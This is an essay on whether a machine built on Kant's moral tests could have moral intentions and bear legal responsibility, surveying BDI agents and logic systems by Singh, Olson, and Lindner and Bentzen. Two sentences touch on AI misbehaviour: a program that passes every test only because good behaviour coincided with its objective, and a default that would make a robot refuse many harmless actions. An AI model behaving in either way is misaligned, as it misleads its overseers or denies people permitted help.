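# Kantian Robots: Moral Intentions and Legal Responsibility

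## What a Kantian robot would be, and what legal responsibility is

A Kantian robot is a machine designed to act only on principles that pass the moral tests of the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), and to act on them for the reasons those tests approve. The idea raises the question, for philosophy and computing, of whether a machine could have good intentions and whether they would be its own. It also raises the legal question of whether the machine or the people who made and used it are responsible when it hurts somebody.

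A robot could have moral intentions without being legally responsible for what it does, because courts do not infer legal duty from good will. They order companies to pay, although few people think a company has a conscience, and they excuse small children who know they have done wrong. A robot with a good will might still have no money, no standing as a defendant, and nothing that a court could usefully take away.

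### Kant's tests

Kant's tests apply to maxims, the principles people act on, and to actions only through their maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the form of a maxim as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of action, C a type of circumstance and E an end. Suppose someone oversleeps and writes to her manager that the train broke down. Her maxim is something like "when I am late, I will invent an excuse in order to avoid a reprimand". A colleague whose train did break down may send the same message but act on a different maxim.

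A maxim is a person's own principle, and Kant acknowledged in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that it often reflects her ignorance or inclinations. A moral law has to hold for every rational being, whatever that being wants. The supreme moral law is the categorical imperative. Kant contrasted it with hypothetical imperatives, which apply only to someone who has adopted a certain end. For example, "Set an alarm for five" applies to a traveller only while she intends to catch an early flight, whereas "Do not cheat the person you are travelling with" still applies if she changes her plans.

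Kant held that there is only one categorical imperative, though he stated it in several ways. The formula of universal law permits a person to act only on a maxim that she can at the same time will as a law for everyone. Following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays this out as a procedure:

1. State the maxim.
2. Recast it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances acts on it.
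3. Check whether the maxim is even conceivable in a world with that law.
4. If it is, check whether one could rationally will to act on it there.

Kant gives the example of a man who needs money and considers borrowing it on a promise to repay that he knows he will not keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises. The man's maxim fails at step 3 because its universal adoption would destroy the practice it depends on. Kant's moral objection is that the borrower wants the rule to hold for other people but makes an exception for himself. Kant also considered that a liar may lose more in trust than he gains in money, but he classed this as a matter of prudence.

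A maxim of never helping anyone passes step 3, because a world without help is conceivable. It fails at step 4, because anyone who wills it will sometimes need help and would have willed away their own hope of getting it. A maxim that fails at step 3 gives a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions for convenience. One that fails at step 4 gives an imperfect duty, in this case to help others sometimes and to some extent, with latitude about whom and when. The procedure looks enough like an algorithm that programmers have tried to implement it, although Kant thought that applying moral laws to particular circumstances often takes judgment as well.

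Readers who like Kant mostly like him for the formula of humanity, which requires a person to treat humanity, in herself and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". The word "merely" means that the formula allows most of the ways people use one another every day. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a passenger uses a taxi driver for transport but does him no wrong so long as he chose the work freely and she treats him in ways he could consent to, for instance by paying the agreed fare. If she slips out at a red light without paying, she has used him merely as a means. The false promise also violates the formula, since the lender cannot share in an end that the borrower conceals from him.

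"Humanity" in this formula means the capacity to set ends and pursue them by reason, not the human species. Kant insisted that the moral law binds all rational beings, not only humans. His theory therefore doesn't exclude a machine for being made of metal, but the machine would have to be rational in Kant's demanding sense.

### Doing right because it is right

The second half of the definition of a Kantian robot, acting for the right reasons, comes from a distinction that Kant explained with the example of a shopkeeper. The shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child, as duty requires. But Kant supposes that he does so only because honesty is profitable in a busy trade, not because it is right or because he is especially fond of his customers. So he acts in conformity with duty, but not from duty.

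Kant's own passage has only the calculating shopkeeper. The philosopher David Velleman adds a second, who would prefer to shortchange his customers and refrains solely because it is forbidden. A customer could not tell the two apart. Kant cares about the difference because conformity on the wrong grounds is "contingent and precarious". The calculating shopkeeper loses his reason to be honest when he serves a tourist who will never come back and nobody is watching. Engineers have the same worry about a program that behaves well in every test because good behaviour happened to coincide with whatever its builders had it maximise.

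Many readers find the doctrine cold. Kant denies true moral worth to the person who helps others because he enjoys it, and grants it to one who helps even though his own grief has deadened his sympathy. It seems odd to think less of a kindness to a friend because affection prompted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's defenders reply that he need not object to affection, as long as duty would have been a sufficient reason without it. Scholars still dispute whether he meant only that. On this milder reading, though, a robot would not need a suppressed wish to cheat or an unfeeling temperament. It would only need to be organised so that the wrongness of an action is enough to rule it out.

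Moral motives are also hard to prove. Kant thought that no example could show for certain that the law alone had moved someone's will, because fear of disgrace or some vaguer worry might have influenced it unnoticed. With some programs, an engineer has better evidence because she can look up which stored goal led to which action, but this doesn't settle whether a stored goal amounts to a motive.

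### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

We usually explain actions by beliefs and desires. We say, for example, that a woman took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Some philosophers have held that intentions consist only of beliefs and desires, a view Michael Bratman calls the desire-belief model in *Two Faces of Intention*. His own view, developed in Bratman (1987), is a planning theory, in which intentions are elements of partial plans. A woman may want to spend Saturday at the sea and also want to spend it in the mountains. Once she intends to go to the sea, she stops weighing the two options and starts working out the rest of the plan, such as which train to take. Her desire for the mountains may be as strong as before, but it no longer determines what she does on Saturday.

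Programmers found this theory useful. Rao and Georgeff (1991) built a formal logic around it that gives intention equal status with belief and desire. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) then connected the logic to working software, including OASIS, an air-traffic management system that was being tested at Sydney airport. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent is a program that stores information it treats as true, its goals and its commitments to act, and uses these to choose its actions.

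In the air-traffic case, the beliefs are information about wind, runways and aircraft. They can be wrong or out of date, because a wind reading covers one place at one moment. The desires are objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01, and keeping as many aircraft as possible moving through the runway. These objectives may conflict. A selection procedure uses the beliefs and desires to choose a course of action, and the intention is the stored record of that choice.

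A stored intention lets the program keep to its plan and reconsider only when something significant changes. Choosing afresh at every step takes time, and the wind may shift during the calculation. If the program instead ran every plan to the end, as conventional programs do, it could deliver aircraft on a schedule that the weather has already made unworkable. The designer decides how readily the program reconsiders. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, a blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments, a single-minded agent will drop a commitment when its beliefs change, and an open-minded agent will drop one when either its beliefs or its desires change.

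The logic behind this starts from a tree of possible futures, in which some branches are the system's choices and others are chance outcomes. Rao and Georgeff remove the chance points one by one, making a separate tree for each possible outcome, until they have a set of possible worlds that contain only choices. Beliefs represent the probabilities of these worlds, and desires represent the payoffs of paths through them. Intentions represent the path or paths that are best under the designer's chosen decision rule.

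Rao and Georgeff discuss a requirement, proposed by other researchers, that an agent should not automatically intend everything it believes will result from its intended actions. Suppose the system intends to hold a flight for twenty minutes and believes that the delay will make passengers miss their connections. It need not intend the missed connections. Lawyers similarly distinguish what a person aims at from what she merely foresees.

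A Kantian maxim fits this architecture well. The circumstance C corresponds to a belief, the end E to a desire, and the action A to an intention, so a designer who wants a robot to examine its own maxims can find them in the program. But the architecture has no moral content of its own (OASIS dealt with landing times), and "belief" and "intention" here are names for parts of a program. Kant wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws. A BDI agent with a moral rule in its database contains a representation of the rule, but this leaves open whether the agent recognises the rule as binding or is merely governed by it, as a falling stone is by gravity.

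A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and deserve praise or blame for what it does. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Kant as requiring that such a being regard itself as free, and as subject to standards it imposes on itself through its own reason. In the entry's view, present AI systems are nowhere near this and belong with infants, pets and hurricanes among the things that can act neither morally nor immorally.

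### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" has at least four senses that matter here. People use only one of them when they say that a hurricane was responsible for the damage. A single road accident can illustrate these senses. A courier reads a message on his phone while driving his employer's van, and he knocks down a cyclist.

The courier caused the injury, but so did the van and perhaps a wet road, since something can cause harm without having a mind. The courier can also be morally blamed, because he knew he shouldn't read while driving. If he had instead suffered a heart attack that nobody could have predicted, he would have caused the same injury but deserved no blame.

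Liability is the legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying compensation for costs such as the cyclist's hospital bill. In English and American law, an employer is normally liable too when an employee drives negligently in the course of his work, even if the employer trained him well and banned phones from the cab.

For most serious crimes, a person can be punished only if she acted with mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"), a mental state such as purpose or recklessness. Someone who leaves a restaurant with another guest's umbrella because she mistakes it for her own has to return it, but she hasn't committed theft.

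A robot can be responsible in the causal sense. It is open to blame only if it is a moral agent, so the philosophical question about its intentions is decisive for blame. That question often hardly matters for compensation, because many legal systems make the manufacturer of a defective product pay without proof that anyone was at fault. A machine's intentions would seem to matter most for punishment, since a prosecutor has to prove a state of mind, but the criminal law would first have to recognise the machine as a defendant. Kant himself separated law, which can compel outward conduct, from ethics, which also concerns motives.

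The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that efforts to make AI "ethical" may tempt people to shift their own duties onto it, when those duties stay with the designers, testers, users and policymakers. This claim is about moral responsibility, so a legislature could accept it and still decide, for practical reasons, to make a machine a defendant. Legislatures have long done something similar with companies.

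### A company and a small child

A legal person is an entity, such as a company, that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties in its own name. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease, sue its landlord and pay a fine, and its debts are generally not its shareholders' debts. It acts through human beings, and when a court needs to know what the company intended, it treats the intentions of certain people as the company's. Some philosophers argue that a well-organised company is a moral agent in its own right, but lawmakers made companies legal persons without settling that question.

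A moral agent can also lack legal personhood, and the clearest cases come from slavery. Legislatures in the American South classed enslaved men and women as property and denied them the power to own goods or make contracts, yet courts tried and punished them for crimes.

A small child is a gentler comparison for a robot, and a closer one. In German law she is a legal person from birth, so she can inherit a house years before she can act on a moral reason. By the age of six she can act on one, at least sometimes. If she throws a stone through a neighbour's window out of spite, she may know that it was wrong and feel ashamed, and her parents will think it right to scold her. But the German Civil Code exempts children under seven from liability for damage, apart from a narrow exception on grounds of fairness, and children under fourteen are not criminally responsible. The neighbour's claim is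 normally against the parents, who have to pay, whatever the girl intended, unless they supervised her properly or the damage would have happened anyway.

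## Testing a maxim by logic: Olson's universal law system

Kant's test takes a maxim and returns a verdict, which raises the question of what a computer would need to run it. The philosopher Thomas Powers (2011) considered three answers in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, an essay first published in 2006.

In the simplest test, the machine deduces from the facts whether a maxim contradicts itself when everyone adopts it, then classifies the maxim as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, had already worried that such a test might be vacuous, because it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims, such as "I will keep my promise by breaking it", which hardly anyone is tempted to adopt. A false promise leads to a contradiction only if the machine also has facts about how promising works, and Powers suggested adding further maxims and "buttressing"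 rules to the test.

A machine could instead reason with common sense, which allows for exceptions. A man who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should normally go, but not if his daughter has just broken her arm. In ordinary logic, adding facts never overturns a proved conclusion. Non-monotonic logics let a machine withdraw the conclusion that the man should go to lunch when the daughter's injury is added to the facts.

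Powers's last suggestion was coherence. The machine compares a new maxim with all the maxims it already holds and adjusts the set until it fits together, much as people revise their beliefs after a surprise. As Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) point out in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, it is unclear how a machine would make this adjustment, and Powers discussed all three views in the abstract without building any of them. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* also sets a modest standard of success. Powers thinks it is no criticism of a machine to say that it only imitates ethical deliberation, since a great many humans may do no better.

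### Singh's theorem prover

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, built a working system that runs in Isabelle, a theorem prover that helps its user find proofs and can list the facts each proof used. Singh chose a dyadic deontic logic, which attaches every obligation to a context. O{A|B} means "A is obligatory in context B". The duty to go to lunch can therefore lapse when the daughter breaks her arm, which is how Singh answers the problem of exceptions.

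A maxim in this system has the form (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". An agent wills the maxim if she does A whenever C holds, and the maxim is effective if the goal comes about exactly when she wills the maxim. Singh adds Kant's test as one axiom, which prohibits any maxim that would be ineffective if everyone willed it. The emphasis on effectiveness follows Korsgaard's *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985). The formalisation adds about a hundred lines of code to an existing library. A counterexample-finding program confirmed that the axiom did not already follow from the basic logic, and it found a model in which all the axioms hold.

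Singh then wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, such as whether the system can prohibit murder and whether it rules out contradictory obligations. The basic logic without Kant's axiom passed none of them. A formalisation that Moshe Kroy published in 1976 passed two, and Singh's passed all eight. Singh picked the tests and used them while developing the system, so the result shows that the system has the properties its designer wanted. It provides little evidence of how the system would judge unfamiliar cases.

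Two longer examples are based on a later essay by Korsgaard. In the first, the system prohibits lying but permits joking, because a liar's goal requires somebody to believe the falsehood and a joker's doesn't. This result needs one assumption about people, that nobody will believe a statement if everyone says it falsely. In the second, a murderer comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Korsgaard argues that lying to him is permissible because he has to hide his intentions, so whoever misleads him is only lying to a liar. Singh's system also finds this lie permissible, but according to a comment in the code, the proof doesn't use the common-sense assumptions taken from Korsgaard, since they are too weak to produce a prohibition.

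The system's definition of a well-formed maxim may also be mistaken. Singh found that the axiom becomes inconsistent unless it excludes badly formed maxims, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". A well-formed maxim must therefore satisfy ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A) in every possible world. But in ordinary logic, "if C then G" is false only when C is true and G is false. Read literally, the definition requires that C always holds, that the goal G never comes about, and that the agent never does A. Such an agent doesn't will the maxim, so it is never true that everyone wills it, and the statement "if everyone wills it, it is ineffective" is true by default. The axiom then prohibits every well-formed maxim, jokes included, and any proof that jokes are permissible must rest on contradictory assumptions. Singh could instead require only that C sometimes holds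 without A or G, but would then have to check the axiom for consistency again.

### What counts as a contradiction

Singh tests whether a maxim would still work if everyone acted on it, whereas Kant wrote about contradiction. Korsgaard distinguishes three things Kant might have meant by "contradiction".

On the logical reading, a maxim fails if its universal adoption would make the action inconceivable. This test works well for false promises, because promising is a convention that universal lying would destroy, but not for violence, which doesn't depend on a convention. Korsgaard gives the example of a mother who kills children that cry at night more than average, to get enough sleep. A world where every mother does this is easy to conceive. A defender of the logical reading might reply that nobody could rationally will such a world, which is the later step in Kant's procedure. But that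 step gives duties with latitude, like the duty to help others, whereas the duty not to kill a child allows no latitude.

Under the teleological reading, a maxim fails if its universal adoption would clash with natural purposes. Murder might be wrong because universal murder would defeat a natural purpose of happiness. A programmer who takes this view has to decide what the natural purposes are and encode them in the machine.

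Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which a maxim is self-defeating if the action would stop achieving its purpose once everyone used it for that purpose. The false promise, for example, would no longer raise money. Singh explains how this covers the tired mother. Her wish to sleep includes a wish to be alive, and in a world where mothers kill noisy children, her own mother might have killed her.

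The computer scientist Taylor Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, adopts the practical reading because it can deal with violence without a special kind of contradiction or a list of natural purposes. It also suits a logician, because it turns the moral question into one about what an agent wills. Korsgaard says that a will contradicts itself if it wills both x and not-x, or things that imply both, but that finding such contradictions requires first knowing what "willing x" involves. Olson tries to specify this with formal rules.

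### Olson's operators and rules

Olson objects to a common approach in machine ethics, which gives the machine a list of rules about actions, such as "do not harm". A machine with that rule would condemn a surgeon for cutting open a willing patient. It also can't tell a company that reduces its pollution out of duty from one that does so for public relations. Olson's logic therefore judges an action together with its purpose. It has four main operators:

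- Does(a, b): agent a does action b. Its negation, ¬Does(a, b), means that a omits b.
- Wills(a, φ): agent a wills that φ be true.
- Causes(Does(a, b), φ): a's doing b causes φ to be true. Omissions can be causes too, as when someone fails to help a drowning child.
- For(φ₁, φ₂): the agent does φ₁ in order to achieve φ₂. This is how Olson writes a maxim.

Six rules give these operators their meaning. The symbol ⊢ means "from this, one may infer", and a stands for the agent.

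| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Causes(φ₁, φ₂) ⊢ φ₁ → φ₂ | If an act causes a result and the agent does the act, the result occurs. |
| R2 | Wills(a, φ) ⊢ ¬Wills(a, ¬φ) | Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite. |
| R3 | φ → ψ ⊢ Wills(a, φ) → Wills(a, ψ) | Whoever wills a thing also wills whatever it entails. |
| R4 | ⊢ Wills(a, φ) → ψ, for some ψ | Willing anything has preconditions, such as being alive. |
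| R5 | For(φ₁, φ₂) ⊢ φ₁ ∧ Wills(a, φ₂) | Whoever acts on a maxim does the act and wills the purpose. |
| R6 | For(φ₁, φ₂) ⊢ Causes(φ₁, φ₂) | The act of a maxim causes its purpose. |

R6 is too strong. Together with R1 and R5, it implies that everyone who acts on a maxim achieves its purpose. A lifeguard who reaches a drowning man too late would therefore not have acted in order to save him. Olson's explanation of R6 makes a more reasonable claim, that a rational agent must *take* her action to be a cause of her purpose. The logic would need a belief operator to express this.

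### From a maxim to a verdict

Olson's running example is Karli, who wants to travel and has no money. She considers promising to repay her friend Jan, without meaning to do so. Her maxim M is:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

To turn this into a universal law, the machine has to remove the particular people. Karli's law can't be that everyone makes false promises to Jan. Olson's method is mechanical. It replaces the agent, and every other name in the purpose, with "every", and it replaces names that occur only in the action with "some". The result is UL(M), the universal law of M:

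∀a₁: Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂: Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))

In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody.

Under the permissibility rule, Karli may act on M if and only if the background facts, together with Wills(karli, UL(M)) and Wills(karli, M), do not lead to a contradiction. She must be able to will both the universal law and her own maxim in the same world. An action is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible.

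A program can condemn a maxim by finding one contradiction, but to permit a maxim it must establish that no contradiction exists. No procedure can do this in all cases for a logic with "every" and "some". Olson adds a default that treats a maxim as impermissible unless the machine can prove it permissible. This is cautious, but a robot that ran out of time would have to refuse many harmless actions.

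The false-promise proof needs three background facts, none of them a moral rule:

- B1: Someone other than Karli also wills to have travel money.
- B2: A promise to repay brings in travel money only if the person who receives it believes it.
- B3: People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Olson admits that B1 is a strong assumption but defends it by arguing that Karli can never be certain she is the only one. The proof first assumes that Karli wills the universal law and derives what else she wills.

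1. By B1 and the universal law, someone makes a false promise. By R3, Karli wills this as well: Wills(karli, ∃a₁, a₂: Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))).
2. By B3, nobody then believes promises to repay. By R3, Karli wills that too: Wills(karli, ∀a₂: ¬BelievesPromise(a₂, promise(a₂))).
3. By B2, promises that nobody believes bring in no money. So Karli wills that no promise to repay is a means to travel money: Wills(karli, ∀a₁, a₂: ¬Causes(Does(a₁, promise(a₂)), HasTravelMoney(a₁))).
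4. Her own false promise is one of these promises, so Wills(karli, ¬Causes(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))).
5. By R2, she does not will the opposite: ¬Wills(karli, Causes(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))).
6. Now assume that she also wills her own maxim. By R6 and R3, she wills that her false promise does bring in the money: Wills(karli, Causes(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))).

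Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so Karli's maxim is not permissible, which in this logic means that it is impermissible: Imp(M).

The verdict is right, but B3 is so strong that the proof doesn't need the universal law. According to B3, a single false promise, including Karli's own, is enough to stop everyone believing promises. If she wills her maxim, she wills to make a false promise (R5), so she wills a world in which nobody believes promises (B3) and hers gets her no money (B2). She also wills that her promise gets her the money (R6), so she contradicts herself even if nobody else acts on her maxim.

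Kant's liar, by contrast, succeeds as long as other people keep their word, so his maxim fails only when it is universalised. Korsgaard warns that a contradiction in the universalised maxim doesn't prove that there is one in the maxim itself. B3 is also unfair to honest people, because if the background facts include a single false promise, made by anyone to anyone, no promise brings in money and an honest borrower's maxim fails along with Karli's.

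Olson partly acknowledges this, noting that "every" and "some" can't express the fact that promising survives the occasional lie, and hopes to add quantifiers for "few" and "most". A simpler change would be enough for this proof: B3 could say that if everyone who wants travel money makes false promises, nobody believes them. A lone liar would then do no damage, and Karli's maxim would fail only in the world of the universal law. The machine would still lack information about how many lies the practice can survive.

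### Murder, surgery and refusing to help

In Olson's next case, Karli considers murdering the other candidate for a job to get hired and hold the job securely. Olson assumes that this works only if nobody murders her, and that someone else wants to be hired over her. If everyone acted on her maxim, that person would murder Karli, so murdering the other candidate would not get her a secure job. Unlike the previous proof, this one depends on the universal law.

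The result also depends on the word "securely". Suppose Karli wants Jan dead and doesn't care what happens afterwards. In a world where everyone murders the people they want dead, murdering Jan would still be effective. If nobody wants Karli dead, there is no contradiction and the murder is permissible. If somebody does, she wills her own death by willing the universal law, which contradicts R4 because she must be alive to will anything. But Olson classes contradictions of that kind as sources of imperfect duties, so Karli's duty would be to refrain from murder only sometimes and to some extent.

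Olson discusses the surgeon example in one paragraph, without a proof. Karli cuts into Jan, a willing patient, to save her life. If every surgeon did so, cutting would still save lives, so Olson concludes that the maxim is permissible. The same argument works for an unwilling patient, because cutting saves her life whether or not she agreed to it, and neither the action nor the purpose includes consent. A programmer could add the fact that people would avoid hospitals if surgeons ignored refusals, but operating on an unwilling patient is wrong even if everyone else keeps going to hospitals. The formula of humanity, which Lindner and Bentzen (2018) implemented in software in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, is better suited to this objection.

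In the last case, Karli decides never to help anyone, to have time for leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wills leisure, and that no rational agent can live without help from others, since we all need care as infants and doctors when we are ill. If everyone acted on Karli's maxim, nobody would help her and she would not be alive. So she wills that she is not alive, while R4 requires that she is.

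Olson uses the difference between these contradictions to separate Kant's perfect and imperfect duties. When Karli makes a false promise or murders for a job, she wills both that her action causes her purpose and that it doesn't. This is a contradiction in conception, which creates a perfect duty never to do the action for that purpose. When she refuses to help, the contradiction concerns something she needs in order to will anything. This is a contradiction in the will, which creates an imperfect duty to help someone at some point. Olson presents this distinction as an advance on Singh's system, which does not separate the two kinds of duty.

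It is less clear how the last argument applies to a robot. A robot was never an infant and isn't alive, so by R4 it couldn't will anything. A designer could replace "alive" with "in working order" and note that robots need electricity and repairs. But a robot that could maintain itself would then have no duty to help anyone. Olson says that the system needs only non-moral background knowledge, not moral intuitions, but whoever supplies that knowledge strongly influences the verdicts.

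### Who describes the maxim?

Olson's logic doesn't form maxims. Someone has to supply the maxim, already written in symbols, and its description of the act may leave out what matters. Olson's example is describing Jan's murder as "Karli destroys a collection of cells". The description is true, and a maxim that uses it might pass the test. Olson also mentions Oedipus, who killed a stranger on the road without knowing that the man was his father. "I will kill this stranger" and "I will kill my father" describe the same act, but a test applied only to the first can't rule out the second.

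The opposite trick is to add detail to the maxim. Singh discusses the maxim of lying for easy money if one's name is John Doe. If everyone adopted it, only the John Does would lie, and people would go on trusting everyone else. Kant's critics call this tailoring. To rule out the name as morally irrelevant, the machine needs a way to tell which circumstances are relevant.

Olson avoids the John Doe problem by leaving circumstances out of maxims. Olson's logic therefore can't distinguish between breaking a lunch appointment because a film is on and breaking it because a child is hurt, unless someone writes the difference into the action or the purpose. Leaving them out doesn't prevent tailoring either, because a dishonest programmer can still tailor the description of the action, as in the collection of cells example.

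A bad description can also make a harmless act fail the test. In another of Singh's examples, a man wants to share his life with another man, and a critic of Kant takes his maxim to be that, as a man, he will marry a man. The critic says that if all men did this, sexual reproduction would stop. Kantians often reply that the man's real maxim is to marry a man if he loves him, which everyone can adopt. Reaching that version requires the knowledge that people usually marry for love, which a theorem prover doesn't have.

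Olson calls the system's reliance on ready-made maxims "a sincere limitation". Philosophers such as Onora O'Neill and Barbara Herman have argued that describing an action properly takes moral judgment. Olson accepts that the system may reduce the need for human moral intuition without removing it. Singh suggests writing rules of thumb about which circumstances are morally relevant, or training a machine-learning system to produce the maxims. Sanwoolu, of the University of Kansas, proposes that the categorical imperative should guide the creation of an AI system's maxims as well as test them.

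A language model could probably write a decent first draft of a maxim, since it was trained on so many human descriptions of what people do and why. But Singh's main complaint about learned ethics would apply to that draft. Singh cites Delphi, a system that learned moral judgments from human examples, and whose early versions rated genocide acceptable if it made everyone happy. Nobody could say why Delphi gave its answers, because no explicit theory lay behind them. If a model like that describes the maxims, it will be hard to inspect the choice of description, even though the proofs are easy to inspect. Designers could reduce the risk by testing several descriptions of each action and sending the case to a person when the verdicts differ.

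### Willing everything that follows

R3 says that anyone who wills a thing also wills whatever it entails. Suppose a woman drills into her wall to put up a shelf, and knows that the noise will wake the baby next door. By R3, she wills that the baby wakes up. The requirement that Rao and Georgeff discuss for software agents would rule out this conclusion.

Counting foreseen effects as willed can also reverse the moral verdict in Olson's system. Suppose the woman is fond of the baby and wills that it stay asleep. Because she foresees that her drilling will wake it, she also counts as willing that it wake. R2 forbids willing both, so her maxim of putting up a shelf is impermissible. Another neighbour, who doesn't care whether the baby sleeps, is permitted to drill. The obvious repair is to count only an agent's ends and chosen means as willed, and to record foreseen effects separately. The machine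 should still take those effects into account, since waking a baby to put up a shelf may be inconsiderate even when nobody intends it.

R3 has a worse problem. Olson's proofs apply it to conditionals that come from the background facts, such as B3. In ordinary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. So if the background facts include that Karli has no travel money yet, then "if Karli has travel money, it is raining" and "if Karli has travel money, it is not raining" are both true. Since she wills to have the money, R3 implies that she wills both that it is raining and that it isn't. Her maxim therefore fails, and it would fail in the same way if she planned to earn the money by washing cars. Nobody could permissibly pursue a goal that was recorded as unfulfilled in the machine's background facts.

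The proofs in the paper avoid this only because their background facts omit Karli's present lack of money. Logicians usually restrict rules like R3 to conditionals that the logic itself can prove. Olson could do the same, but B1, B2 and B3 are ordinary facts about the world, so the system would also need a rule to determine which such facts Karli may carry into the world she imagines.

### Helping others in order to have leisure

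From the case of refusing to help, Olson derives a positive duty:

Obl(For(∃a: Does(karli, help(a)), LeisureTime(karli)))

Olson paraphrases this formula as "karli must help some agent(s)", but it means that she must help someone in order to have time for leisure, because Olson's definition of obligation negates the action in the forbidden maxim and keeps the purpose. By R6, Karli's helping would also have to cause her leisure. Helping a friend move house, for example, would more likely leave her with less free time. If it did leave her with more, she would resemble Kant's calculating shopkeeper, who gives honest change because it is profitable.

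*Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests* rejects this kind of step, denying that when a maxim fails Kant's tests, there is a positive duty to adopt its contradictory. On that view, the argument about help shows only that Karli may not adopt the policy of never helping for the sake of leisure. Olson's account of imperfect duties does mention an end that the agent has to adopt, but in this case the end is that Karli be alive, whereas Kant wanted her to care about what happens to the other person. A designer could keep the prohibition, drop the derived duty, and make other people's welfare a purpose in its own right.

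Even then the logic couldn't express acting from duty. It allows only first-order formulas as purposes, and the operators for "permissible" and "obligatory" don't belong to first-order logic. The logic can represent Karli acting to have money or leisure, but not acting because it is her duty. It can rule out some bad purposes, which a list of forbidden actions can't do. It would correctly classify the calculating shopkeeper's honesty as permissible, but it couldn't express that he lacks the motive of duty.

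For prohibitions, a designer may not need to write the motive into the maxim. She could build a robot that runs every maxim through a repaired version of the test and rejects any that fails, no matter how much the robot would gain by acting on it. An action's wrongness would then be enough to stop the robot, which is all the milder reading of Kant requires.

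## Detecting the use of people as means: Lindner and Bentzen's program

The formula of humanity seems to fit the case of a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient better than Olson's universal law test does, because it concerns what she does to him. Felix Lindner, a computer scientist at the University of Freiburg, and Martin Mose Bentzen, of the Technical University of Denmark, wrote the first program to work out the formula in detail, and published it in 2018. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, they call their version a rational reconstruction of Kant's central ideas. They cared more about making a procedure exact enough to judge particular actions than about interpreting Kant correctly.

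The program belongs to HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library for judging one situation by several moral theories. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) had already implemented utilitarianism and the principle of double effect, which accepts some harm as a side effect but never as a means. They had also built a robot, IMMANUEL, that explains its verdicts aloud. HERA's models of situations, which people had to build by hand, didn't include those affected by an action until the Kantian program added them.

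### Causal agency models

A causal agency model describes a situation with variables that are either true or false. In Lindner and Bentzen's simplest example, somebody presses a light switch in order to read. The action is *press*, the consequences are *lightOn* and *canReadBook*, and there is one background condition, *bulbBroken*. Two equations link them:

lightOn := press ∧ ¬bulbBroken

canReadBook := lightOn

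Whoever builds the model decides whether the bulb is broken and which action to examine, and the program calculates the rest. The equations must not be circular, so the program can always work forwards from the action to its last consequence.

An event y causes an event z, written y ⇝ z, if both happen and z would not have happened without y. Lawyers call this a but-for cause. To check for it, the program sets y to false, ignores whatever equation normally determines y, and recalculates. If *press* is set to false, *canReadBook* becomes false too, so *press* causes *canReadBook*. By this definition, every event that happens also causes itself.

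The model also contains three lists. The first gives the people the action might affect, including the agent. The second gives the goals of each action, here *canReadBook*. The third shows which events affect which people, with a plus sign for a good effect, such as being able to read has on the reader, and a minus sign for a bad one. The signs don't show how large an effect is, so a stubbed toe and a death both get a minus.

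### Means, ends and a trolley

An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none of its goals affects her negatively. Lindner and Bentzen found it harder to say what treating someone as a means involves, so they offer two definitions, for an action a and a person p:

- Reading 1: there is an event v such that a ⇝ v, v affects p, and v ⇝ g for some goal g.
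- Reading 2: there is an event v such that a ⇝ v and v affects p.

Reading 1 asks whether the agent's goal depends on something the action does to p. Reading 2 asks only whether the action does anything to p. On either reading, it doesn't matter whether the effect is good or bad, and the action itself can be the event v. The program then permits an action if and only if, for every person p:

Means(p) → End(p)

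That is, it permits an action that treats people as means as long as it treats all of them as ends too.

The readings disagree about the trolley problem, a standard example in moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill one person instead. This table works through Lindner and Bentzen's model of pulling the lever:

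| Variable | Equation | Effect of pulling | Goal? | End? | Means, Reading 1? | Means, Reading 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| survive1 to survive5 | := pull | the five live (+) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| survive6 | := ¬pull | the sixth person dies (−) | no | no | no | yes |
| **Verdict on pulling** | | | | | permitted | forbidden |

The five count as means only because their survival affects them and, by the definition above, causes itself. This doesn't count against pulling the lever, since they are also ends. If the bystander pulled the lever and the sixth person somehow survived, the five would still be safe. His death therefore doesn't cause their survival, so under Reading 1 the bystander doesn't use him as a means. If hitting him were the only way to stop the trolley, the bystander's goal would depend on the collision, and pulling the lever would be impermissible under Reading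 1 too.

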